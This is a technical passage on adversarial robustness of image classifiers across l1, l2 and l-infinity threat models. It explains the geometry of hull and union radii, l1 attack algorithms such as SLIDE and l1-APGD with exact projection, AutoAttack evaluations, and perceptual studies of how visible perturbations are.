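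The hull matters for affine classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the input values plus a constant. The boundary between any two classes is then flat. If no perturbation in either ball changes the answer, both balls lie on the correct side of every such boundary. Any average of two points on the same side of a flat boundary is also on that side, so no perturbation in the hull changes the answer either. An ℓ2 ball that fits inside the hull therefore contains no adversarial perturbation, even if much of it lies outside the two balls.

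Croce and Hein prove that the largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The formula holds whenever neither of the two balls contains the other. Their proof works through the faces of the hull, but there is a shorter route for ℓ2 that uses the gains.

1. A ball of radius r fits inside the hull exactly when r‖g‖₂ is never larger than the better of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gains.
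2. Rescale g so that the better gain is 1. Then no entry of g exceeds 1/ε₁, and the entries add up to at most 1/ε∞ in absolute value.
3. The tightest case is the g with the largest ℓ2 norm. To get it, set as many entries as possible to the maximum, 1/ε₁, and put what is left of the total into one more entry.
4. There is room for ⌊ε₁/ε∞⌋ full entries, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the leftover entry is α/ε₁. This gives ‖g‖₂² = (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)/ε₁², and r = 1/‖g‖₂.

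At the standard radii, ε₁/ε∞ = 382.5, which has fractional part α = 0.5, so r = 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.614. The gradient that determines r has 382 entries of equal size and one half as large, and its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gains are equal. Because α barely affects r, √(ε₁ε∞) approximates it well.

Croce and Hein (2022) apply the formula to these radii in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*. They give 0.6178 instead of 0.614, but the argument holds with either figure because the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is smaller than both. An affine classifier that withstands ℓ1 attacks of radius 12 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 must also withstand every ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, so adding the ℓ2 attack to the evaluation can't lower its union accuracy.

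The box allows a narrow exception, in which the ℓ2 attack gains more than both of the others. Suppose an affine classifier's gradient is 100 for twenty of the values and 1 for the other 3052, and the twenty can move by only 0.1 before they reach the edge of their range, while the others are far from the edge of theirs. The best ℓ1 perturbation gains 200 from the twenty values and 10 from using the rest of its budget on the others. The best ℓ∞ perturbation gains about 158. An ℓ2 perturbation can move the twenty values by the full 0.1 and all the others by 0.004, for a gain of just over 212, which is only about 1% more than the ℓ1 gain.

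### What changes when the classifier is curved

A neural network need not be safe between the two balls, because its decision boundaries can bend. Robustness inside both balls then guarantees only the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside their union, and that has radius

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

The formula gives the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that leaves both balls. Such a perturbation must change at least one value by ε∞ or more, and its changes must add up to at least ε₁. The shortest one changes one value by ε∞ and shares the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ equally among all the others. For CIFAR-10 its length is 0.218, less than half the usual ℓ2 radius.

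That shortest perturbation moves one value by eight brightness steps and each of the other 3071 by about one step. A slightly larger version lies outside both balls, and a curved decision boundary could bend toward the original image at that point without entering either ball. The classifier would then withstand every ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attack within those balls but fail against an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.22. The radius for the union shrinks as d grows, while the radius for the hull does not depend on d, so the gap between them widens with image size.

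Common networks fall between these two cases. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network built from them is affine within each of a huge number of regions. If one region contains both balls around an image, the hull result holds exactly for that image, but standard training does nothing to make the regions that large. In 2022 Croce and Hein conjectured that the result would still hold approximately.

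They tested this on a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, that was already robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. They trained several copies for three more epochs on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, varying both radii between copies but keeping their product constant. The hull radius therefore stayed at about 0.61, while the union radius more than tripled between (ε₁ = 6, ε∞ = 16/255) and (ε₁ = 24, ε∞ = 4/255). The copies had similar ℓ2 robustness across a range of radii, whereas it should have varied a great deal if it depended on the union.

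This supports the hull as a rule of thumb but does not guarantee it, because all the copies started from the same robust network and had only three epochs to diverge. The ℓ2 attack may also break some individual images that the other two attacks miss, even though the averages are similar.

### How the ranking changes with the radii

Two other settings from *RAMP* change one radius each, and both make the ℓ2 ball too large for the hull.

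With ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of 12, 1.5 and 8/255, the hull radius is still 0.614, but the ℓ2 radius is now more than twice that. No ball contains another, though the ℓ2 ball nearly contains the ℓ∞ ball, whose corners have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. For a gradient with k equal entries, the ℓ2 gain is 1.5√k, the largest of the three from k = 65 to k = 2286. At k = 382, the ℓ2 gain is about 29, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gains are close to 12. An ℓ2 attack can now break an affine classifier that withstands both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

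With radii of 12, 0.5 and 2/255, the ℓ2 radius is back to its usual value, but the smaller ℓ∞ ball reduces the hull radius to 12/√1530 ≈ 0.307. The ℓ2 attack has the largest gain whenever k is above 576. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball have an ℓ2 norm of only 0.435, so every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation is also an allowed ℓ2 perturbation. The ℓ∞ attack is therefore redundant for any classifier, linear or not.

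Measured accuracies follow these calculations fairly closely. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with E-AT, a method that uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The first row comes from Croce and Hein, and the other two come from *RAMP*.

| Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 53.0% | 66.4% | 43.0% | 42.4% |
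| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 52.9% | 25.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 55.4% | 64.1% | 73.3% | 55.4% |

The strongest attack uses a different norm in each row. The first two rows are the most direct comparison, because E-AT never uses the ℓ2 radius and the two networks had the same training radii. Tripling the ℓ2 radius changed the ℓ2 attack from the weakest of the three to the strongest.

In the last row, the ℓ2 attack could have added failures because its radius exceeds the hull radius, but none show up in the figures. Union accuracy equals ℓ1 accuracy for all six networks that *RAMP* reports at these radii, so a ball that extends beyond the hull can add failures but is not likely to add them.

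In 2019, Croce and Hein chose each ℓ1 radius so that √(ε₁ε∞) was slightly larger than the ℓ2 radius they wanted, which made the ℓ2 ball fit inside the hull. Their 2022 ImageNet radii of 255, 2 and 4/255 put the ℓ2 ball almost exactly at the edge of the hull, since √(255 × 4/255) = 2. Scionis and colleagues use ImageNet radii of 40, 3 and 4/255, which give a hull radius of only 0.79, so their ℓ2 attack has far more room to find errors that the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks miss.

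Which norm is stronger therefore depends on both the radii and the gradient. At the standard radii, ℓ1 has the larger linear gain for a gradient concentrated on 100 values, and ℓ∞ has the larger gain for one spread over 1000. If the ℓ∞ radius drops to 2/255, the two gains are equal at 1530 values instead of about 383, so ℓ1 has the larger gain for both gradients.

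## Making the ℓ1 attack work

The textbook ℓ1 step changes only one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3072 values per gradient computation. With ten iterations, which is common in adversarial training, an attack that starts from the original image can change at most ten values. Each value can move by at most 1, so the attack leaves at least 2 of the 12 units of ℓ1 budget unused, and usually far more.

More iterations do not fully solve the problem. A step of length 1 pushes the chosen value to the edge of its range, where its gradient may still be the largest and point outward. The next step pushes the same value past the edge, clipping undoes the change, and the attack can repeat this until its iterations run out.

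### Moving several values at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave up the steepest direction in exchange for speed. Their attack, SLIDE (short for Sparse ℓ1 Descent), changes all the values with gradients in the top few percent and moves each by the same amount. It has two settings, a step length γ and a percentile q:

1. Start with δ = 0.
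2. Compute the gradient g at x + δ.
3. Ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 if its gradient points out of the range.
4. Set eᵢ = sign(gᵢ) where |gᵢ| is at or above the q-th percentile of the gradient magnitudes, and eᵢ = 0 elsewhere.
5. Replace δ with δ + γe/‖e‖₁, which is a step with an ℓ1 norm of γ.
6. Project δ onto the ℓ1 ball, and return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

With q = 99%, each step changes about 31 of the 3072 values. Croce and Hein tested SLIDE at ε = 12 with a step length of 3.06, which moves each of those values by about 0.1.

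Each step has a smaller linear gain than the textbook step. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0), splitting a step of length α equally between the first two coordinates gains 2α instead of 3α. But over many steps, spreading the update across several coordinates raises the loss much faster. On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 1000 steps, Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE with a suitable q reached a far higher loss than the textbook attack. It also beat an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, whose step size at iteration k is proportional to 1/k. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that this schedule gives too much weight to the first few steps, which makes the attack more likely to end at a poor local maximum.

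Maini and colleagues used a similar step. At each iteration they drew a random whole number k between 5 and 20 and moved k values by α/k each, skipping any value the step would take out of its range. With their CIFAR-10 step size of 1.0, each of these values moved by 0.05 to 0.2. They report that the randomness reduced gradient masking in the networks they trained.

In both attacks, the user chooses how many values to change per step, and a bad choice can make a network look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, changing roughly 3, 9, 31, 92 or 307 values per step. The default of 31 gave the strongest attack on eight networks, 92 was best on three, and 3 was best on one. On a network that Augustin and colleagues trained for ℓ2 robustness, robust accuracy was 48.8% with 31 values per step and 74.1% with 307.

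### The steepest step inside the box

A better choice comes from putting the box constraint into the optimisation problem instead of handling it afterwards. The best single step from the original image x then solves

maximise g·v over all v with ‖v‖₁ ≤ ε and x + v in [0,1]^d

Each value has a limited amount of room in the direction of its gradient. Call it zᵢ, which is 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive and xᵢ if gᵢ is negative. The best vᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, so only its size aᵢ is left to choose:

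maximise |g₁|a₁ + … + |g_d|a_d, with 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ zᵢ and a₁ + … + a_d ≤ ε

Every unit of budget spent on value i gains |gᵢ|. If some budget sits on a value with a small gradient while a value with a larger gradient still has room, moving that budget across raises the total. The solution is therefore greedy: fill the value with the largest |gᵢ| to the edge of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. (The proposition in Croce and Hein has the sorting order reversed, but their proof uses the right one.)

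Here is an example with five values and ε = 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value xᵢ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient gᵢ | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Room zᵢ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Best change vᵢ | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Budget left | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first three values move to the edge of their range and the fourth uses the remaining 0.2 of the budget, for a linear gain of 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.2. The textbook step would put the whole budget on the first value, for a predicted gain of 5. But that value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so the actual gain is 0.5.

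The box thus makes the steepest step less sparse without any tuning. If the starting values are uniformly random, each has 0.5 of room on average, and the last value changed has on average about 1/3 more room than the remaining budget can use. The expected number of changed values is then about 2(ε + 1/3), or 24.67 for ε = 12, which matches Croce and Hein's exact figure. They also prove a simpler lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 here.

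Real images are not uniformly random. In an image with only pure black and pure white, each value has either a full unit of room or none, so the fill changes exactly 12 values. The right number of values to change depends on the image and the gradient, which is an argument against fixing it in advance, as SLIDE does.

### Projecting without wasting the budget

The box affects the projection too. Both earlier attacks project onto the ℓ1 ball and then clip to [0,1]. The result is always an allowed perturbation, but it often isn't the closest one, and it tends to leave part of the budget unused.

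Suppose an update has moved the first four of the same five values by 0.5 each in the direction of their gradients. The perturbation is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0), with an ℓ1 norm of 2. Projecting onto the ball of radius 1 reduces each of these changes by 0.25, giving (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0). Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1 and the second to 0.2, because those values have no more room. The final perturbation is (0.1, −0.2, 0.25, −0.25, 0), and its ℓ1 norm is only 0.8, so the projection shrank the third and fourth changes more than the budget required.

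Exact projection handles both constraints together. If rᵢ is the room in the direction of δᵢ, the new size of each change is

max(0, min(|δᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))

with the same λ ≥ 0 for every value. If the changes already fit the budget once each is capped at its room, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the sizes add up to ε. In the example the first two changes stay at their caps of 0.1 and 0.2, so the other two can share the remaining 0.7. This gives λ = 0.15 and the perturbation (0.1, −0.2, 0.35, −0.35, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of exactly 1. Its linear gain is 3.05, compared with 2.55 after clipping.

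As λ grows, the total size falls piecewise linearly, and the slope changes only where λ equals |δᵢ| or |δᵢ| − rᵢ for some i. To find λ for a real image, Croce and Hein's algorithm sorts these 2d points, moves through them until the total drops below ε, and solves a linear equation for the last piece. Its running time is proportional to d log d, the same as for the ball alone.

They also prove that the exact projection's ℓ1 norm is always at least as large as the clipped one's, and strictly larger under fairly weak conditions. In simulations with random images and gradients, updates to fewer than 50 values (SLIDE's default is 31) left the clipped point far inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. Switching SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues to exact projection made both slightly stronger.

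### The ℓ1-APGD attack

Croce and Hein combined exact projection with an adaptive schedule in an attack called ℓ1-APGD. They did not use the greedy step directly. Changing about 25 of 3072 values at a time would be slow when an attack has only 100 iterations, so they kept SLIDE's equal signed moves and let the number of values shrink during the run:

1. Begin with a step length of ε, and divide it equally among the d/5 values with the largest gradients. On CIFAR-10 that is 614 values, each moving by about 0.02.
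2. After every step, apply the exact projection, and save the new point if its loss is the highest so far.
3. At each checkpoint, which comes every fourth iteration in a run of 100, count the values that the best perturbation changes. The next updates will change two thirds as many.
4. If this new number is at least 95% of the previous one, divide the step length by 1.5, but never go below ε/10. Otherwise reset the step length to ε and restart from the best point.

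For example, if the best perturbation changes 300 values, the next updates change 200. While the number of changed values keeps falling, the attack is still selecting which values to change, so it keeps taking long steps. Once the number levels off, the attack takes shorter steps to refine the sizes of the changes. By the end of a run, the updates change about 2ε values on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the schedule doesn't enforce this.

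A second version also changes the radius. The perturbations with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where many changes are exactly zero or at the edge of the box, and finding them can take many iterations. These points also lie inside any larger ball, where they are easier to approach. The attack therefore runs 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε and 40% at ε, projecting onto the smaller set each time the radius shrinks. Only the last phase produces valid perturbations, so the final result stays within the original threat model.

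Croce and Hein tracked the attacks' progress step by step on two networks. On both, 25 iterations of the single-radius version produced a higher loss and lower robust accuracy than 100 iterations of either earlier attack. Starting at the larger radii improved the result further.

### Comparison with other attacks

The main comparison covered twelve CIFAR-10 networks, with 1000 test images and ε = 12. Besides SLIDE, the competing attacks included EAD, which minimises a mixture of the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 norms, and B&B, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary toward the original. Most attacks ran for 100 iterations, but EAD ran for 900. ℓ1-APGD used the larger starting radii and cross-entropy loss. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the networks, named after the researchers who trained them.

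| Network | Trained for | Clean | EAD | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | ℓ1 | 87.1% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 82.1% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Augustin and colleagues | ℓ2 | 91.1% | 48.9% | 48.8% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| Rice and colleagues | ℓ2 | 89.1% | 37.7% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 27.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 90.3% | 25.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% |
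| Xiao and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 79.4% | 44.9% | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% |

ℓ1-APGD was the strongest attack on every network except the one by Xiao and colleagues. Its lead over the next best attack was only 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four networks whose training included ℓ1 perturbations. On the seven others it was between 3.8 and 5.3 points.

Much of this advantage comes from ℓ1-APGD's efficiency. In a second comparison, Croce and Hein gave SLIDE and B&B ten restarts each, and ran ℓ1-APGD five times with cross-entropy and five times with AutoAttack's targeted loss. On the network by Rice and colleagues, B&B had been 8.1 points behind ℓ1-APGD with 100 iterations, but in the second comparison both reduced accuracy to 24.2%. On Croce and Hein's own network, B&B was slightly ahead, reducing accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% for ℓ1-APGD.

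B&B takes much longer, however. For 1000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 iterations, it took 149 seconds, while ℓ1-APGD took 27 and SLIDE 25. On ImageNet, B&B took about an hour and ℓ1-APGD just over four minutes, so an attacker with limited time could run many more restarts of ℓ1-APGD.

Xiao and colleagues' network masks its gradients, and no schedule for a gradient attack can fully compensate for this. Square Attack, which uses only a network's outputs, reduced this network's robust accuracy to 20.2%. Croce and Hein first had to adapt the attack to ℓ1, because clipping its square-shaped changes to the box worked poorly. Their version enlarges each candidate perturbation threefold and then applies the exact projection, which makes the result sparser.

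The ℓ1 version of AutoAttack consists of the ten ℓ1-APGD runs, FAB, and this Square Attack. It lowered the accuracy of the masked network to 16.9%, below what any of its component attacks achieved alone. As a check, Croce and Hein compared it with five attacks from outside the ensemble, counting an image as broken if any of the five succeeded on it. ℓ1-AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy on seven of the twelve networks, tied on one, and was behind by at most 0.7 points on the other four. It used less than half the total computation of the five attacks.

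### Overestimated ℓ1 robustness

Five of the networks came with published ℓ1 accuracies, and all five figures were too high.

| Network | Published | SLIDE, 100 iterations | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 81.18% | 25.1% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 56.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, trained on every norm's perturbation | 54.0% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
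| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 53.2% | 46.5% |

The errors have different causes. For the first two networks, SLIDE already removes most of the apparent robustness, so the original evaluations must have used a weaker attack than SLIDE, which was available in 2019. For the last two, SLIDE nearly reproduces the published figures, and the newer ensemble lowers robust accuracy by another seven points. The 81.18% figure warrants some caution because Kim and colleagues could not share their network. Croce and Hein trained a replacement with the original code, which matched the published robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy.

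Using a weak ℓ1 attack is even more harmful in training. Maini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network only on perturbations from their ℓ1 attack. It kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but 7.9% under all their ℓ1 attacks together. Most of the drop came from the Pointwise Attack, a black-box method designed to change as few values as possible.

Croce and Hein saw the same failure with SLIDE. They trained a network on ten-step SLIDE perturbations, and at first it resisted both SLIDE and a 100-step ℓ1-APGD attack. Around training iteration 4000, its accuracy fell to nearly zero under ℓ1-APGD but stayed high under SLIDE. Changing 5% of the values per SLIDE step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD gave 59.7% accuracy against the five outside attacks, 7.9 points more than the next best network.

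They suggest that SLIDE's perturbations all change about the same number of values, so the network learns to resist only that kind, but they say they have no final explanation. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier also seen their networks overfit when q was constant during training, which supports the idea. They avoided this by drawing q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so that a step could change from about 15 to 614 values, and by doubling the number of iterations to 20.

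### The minimum-norm version

ℓ1-AutoAttack was still the baseline for Scionis and colleagues in 2026, and they call APGD one of the best attacks for ℓ1. Because it tests only one radius per run, they built a minimum-norm version of it. For ℓ1 it keeps the sparse signed steps, the exact projection and the checkpoints that adjust the number of values. The main change is that each image has its own radius, which moves during the run:

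- The first radius is a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, based on the dual norm of the gradient.
- After a successful step, the radius shrinks toward the norm of the best adversarial perturbation so far.
- After an unsuccessful step, the radius grows.
- The step length changes in proportion to the radius.

A single run then estimates robust accuracy at every radius. The new version of APGD uses most of the computation in their ℓ1 ensembles. In the largest ensemble, it is run with two different losses and takes 9,000 of the 12,000 passes through the network allowed per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

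Scionis and colleagues scored each attack by how close its curve of robust accuracy against radius came to the best curve from all their minimum-norm attacks combined. A perfect match scored 100%. On the 13 held-out networks, the largest ensemble averaged 98.9% and ℓ1-AutoAttack 97.8%. The largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, and one a third of its size did so on eight. The comparison somewhat favours the new ensembles, because their members helped set the reference curve and AutoAttack did not. The researchers also ran AutoAttack at only ten radii per network and drew straight lines between the results.

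## What each attack does well and badly

The gain in a linearised loss ranks the attacks only by strength. An attacker also has to consider where the changes are, how visible they are and how hard good ones are to find. Someone testing a model also cares what kind of weakness each attack can expose.

### ℓ∞: small changes everywhere

An ℓ∞ attack changes almost every value in the image, including the background, because each value has its own limit and leaving one unchanged doesn't let the others change more. The separate limits also make the search easy, because taking signs and clipping require no sorting, and a gradient component with the wrong sign moves only its own value the wrong way.

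The ℓ∞ attack works well when a model's output depends on many input values, and poorly when it depends on only a few.

### ℓ2: changes in proportion to the gradient

An ℓ2 attack makes its largest changes where the loss is most sensitive and only faint ones elsewhere. The search is about as easy as under ℓ∞, and a small error in the gradient usually causes only a small error in the step.

The ℓ2 attack is weak at the usual radius of 0.5, where it was the weakest of the three on the E-AT network. It best suits a model whose sensitivity is neither confined to a few values nor spread evenly over all of them, but it usually needs a larger radius to beat both other attacks.

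### ℓ1: a few large changes

Tran and colleagues examined AutoAttack's ℓ1 perturbations of three CIFAR-10 images. The frog had odd-coloured pixels scattered over part of the picture. The cat had three strange pixels and a clean ring around its nose, and the horse had one red pixel and hind legs that faded out. So the attack can alter part of the object as well as isolated pixels.

The ℓ1 attack has the hardest search of the three. An error in ranking the gradients makes it change the wrong input values, and even with a correct ranking, the textbook step has to be modified. But the attack exposes models that rely on a few input values, including many that adversarial training has made robust to dense noise.

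Croce and Hein argue that sparse changes should not alter a classifier's decision, because they leave most of the image as it was. The argument applies even when the changes are visible, since a person can notice the specks and still recognise a frog. A visible ℓ1 attack can therefore reveal a real fault in the classifier, even if it is a poor way to get an image past a human inspector.

### Measuring visibility

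Tran and colleagues compared the attacks on four measures:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. Higher values mean fainter changes.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows. It is 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. It is 0 for identical images.
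- Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of brightness into the other's, counted as the amount moved times the distance. It is also 0 for identical images.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a network trained with MSD, Maini and colleagues' method for resisting attacks under all three norms. The radii were 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. MPA, the attack introduced in the same paper as these results, chooses a norm separately for each pixel.

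| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ1 | 31.60 | 0.963 | 0.0073 | 0.165 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 40.89 | 0.995 | 0.0012 | 0.109 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 31.16 | 0.958 | 0.0071 | 0.487 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ1 | 30.98 | 0.958 | 0.0117 | 0.189 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 40.89 | 0.995 | 0.0013 | 0.113 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 30.75 | 0.954 | 0.0079 | 0.513 |
| MPA | 32.44 | 0.961 | 0.0074 | 0.380 |

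The ℓ2 attacks distort images least on every measure. Tran and colleagues call the ℓ1 perturbations obvious to the naked eye, but their measurements show little difference overall between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With PGD, ℓ1 perturbations score slightly better than ℓ∞ ones on PSNR and SSIM, much better on Wasserstein distance, and about the same on LPIPS. An ℓ1 attack is clearly the worst only on LPIPS, and only with AutoAttack.

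They also report that MPA is cleaner than the ℓ1 attacks on every metric except Wasserstein distance. That is true of AutoAttack's ℓ1 version, but PGD's ℓ1 version has marginally better SSIM and LPIPS than MPA. They discount the Wasserstein result because both images must be normalised first, which spreads a concentrated change over the whole picture.

### PSNR is the ℓ2 norm in decibels

For an image whose brightest value is 1,

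PSNR = 10 log₁₀ d − 20 log₁₀ ‖δ‖₂

With d = 3072 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5, this gives a PSNR of 40.89. Both ℓ2 attacks have this value in all three of the paper's CIFAR tables, whichever network they attacked, because the radius alone determines it. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves every value by 0.03 has a PSNR of 30.46, close to the two measured values. Tran and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that PSNR is basically ℓ2.

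Comparing attacks by PSNR favours ℓ2 attacks, because all perturbations with at least a given PSNR lie in one ℓ2 ball, and an ℓ2 attack can choose any of them. Comparing by the largest change to any one coordinate would favour ℓ∞ attacks in the same way.

The radii matter even more. Judging by their PSNR, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations have a Euclidean length of about 1.5, three times that of the ℓ2 perturbations, so the ℓ2 ones would be fainter by almost any sensible measure. An ℓ2 radius of 1.5 would lower the PSNR to 31.35, level with the others, and at that radius the ℓ2 attack became the strongest of the three in *RAMP*. The ℓ2 attack therefore looks "clean but weak" more because of its radius of 0.5 than because of the ℓ2 norm.

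The comparison is uneven in two other ways. Tran and colleagues averaged each attack's results only over the images on which it succeeded, so every row covers a different set of images. MPA also stops as soon as it succeeds, whereas the constant PSNR of the ℓ2 attacks implies that they always used their full budget.

### Why specks fade on larger photographs

For ImageNet, Tran and colleagues halved all three radii, to 6, 0.25 and 0.015. They left out Wasserstein distance because the computation did not finish within its iteration limit.

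| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ1 | 50.23 | 0.9994 | 0.0009 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 63.71 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 37.33 | 0.9707 | 0.0003 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ1 | 47.26 | 0.9988 | 0.0026 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 63.71 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 36.76 | 0.9648 | 0.0410 |
| MPA | 36.93 | 0.9617 | 0.0005 |

PGD's ℓ1 perturbations now score 13 decibels higher than its ℓ∞ ones, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Most of the increase comes from image size. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the Euclidean length of a perturbation stays the same, averaging over 49 times as many values adds 16.9 decibels. An ℓ∞ attack doesn't gain these decibels because its limit applies to each value separately, so it can change the extra values by as much as the others.

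The effect is similar for a viewer. One pixel is 1/1024 of a CIFAR-10 image but 1/50,176 of the larger photograph, so at the same display size a speck in the photograph covers 1/49 as much area. There are also fewer specks, because halving the ℓ1 budget roughly halves the number of changed values, from about 25 to about 13.

Tran and colleagues conclude that any reasonable perturbation is practically invisible at this size. For ℓ1, that conclusion depends heavily on their budget of 6. On ImageNet, the budget of 40 in Scionis and colleagues would cover about 80 values, and the budget of 255 in *RAMP* would cover about 510.

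LPIPS also differs from the other two measures here, with PGD's ℓ1 perturbations scoring as more visible than its ℓ∞ ones. AutoAttack's LPIPS under ℓ∞, 0.0410, is more than a hundred times PGD's, although the two attacks have similar PSNR and SSIM. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which could come from a misprint.

### What people notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used p-norms in attacks. Half of those used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

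To test that assumption, researchers showed people three photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. Participants strengthened a change step by step until they could just tell the altered picture from the original. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

One test used a photograph of a cat and two patterns that each changed 288 red values by equal amounts. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 brightness steps when they were scattered at random, but at only 37 when they were around the eyes. Rearranging the same changes doesn't change any p-norm, so no choice of p can explain the difference.

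Each of the usual norms also failed separately:

- On the panda photograph, 96 scattered pixels became noticeable at a median ℓ1 norm of about 35, but noise from the fast gradient sign method only at about 4190.
- On a photograph of a macaw, the median ℓ2 norm was about 4 for a PGD perturbation and 17 for an equal change to every value.
- On the cat, a block of 96 pixels had to change by 35 brightness steps, but a much larger block by only 12, so the ℓ∞ norm misses the effect of area.

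Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 steps, which fits the explanation of why specks fade. An ℓ1 budget of 6 is far below the 35 at which scattered pixels became visible on the panda, and 255 is far above it. This comparison is rough, because a real ℓ1 attack would change fewer values by larger amounts. SSIM and Wasserstein distance (also called earth mover's distance) did not fit the judgements either. The 3-norm came closest but still left a lot of variation.

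*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) reports a more favourable result for ℓ2. Eighteen people rated 360 adversarial images on a five-point scale from imperceptible to very annoying. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.958 for ℓ2, 0.939 for SSIM and only 0.645 for ℓ∞. PSNR also scored 0.958, because it ranks images of the same size in the same order as ℓ2 does.

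The two studies are compatible. The second tested six gradient attacks, all of the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ kind, at strengths from invisible to severe, and more noise is plainly more visible. Sen and colleagues varied the shape and sparsity of the changes, and the norms fail to predict visibility when those differ. The ℓ2 norm's success at predicting the visibility of dense noise is therefore little help in comparing dense noise with specks.

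*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) made the comparison that the MPA tables lack. The researchers showed people an original and its perturbed version for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used the answers to find bounds at which different attacks were about equally visible, then measured each attack's success against a classifier trained to resist that attack. Of five attack types (ℓ2, ℓ∞, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring), ℓ2 was the most successful at a given level of visibility. This supports the view that the usual ℓ2 radius is simply small, but they did not test ℓ1.

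They also found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and visibility when LPIPS was computed from the activations of AlexNet, an older image network. Sen and colleagues had found that distances in the last hidden layer of another network, Inception V3, fitted human judgements poorly. But Inception V3 was also the network they had attacked, and attacks are designed to disturb the target's internal activations. LPIPS compares many layers, and here AlexNet was not the classifier under attack.

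Evidence on ℓ1 itself is limited. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five images closest to an original from up to 20 candidates. Their ranking differed from the ranking by ℓ1 norm, but the experiment did not compare ℓ1 attacks with others.

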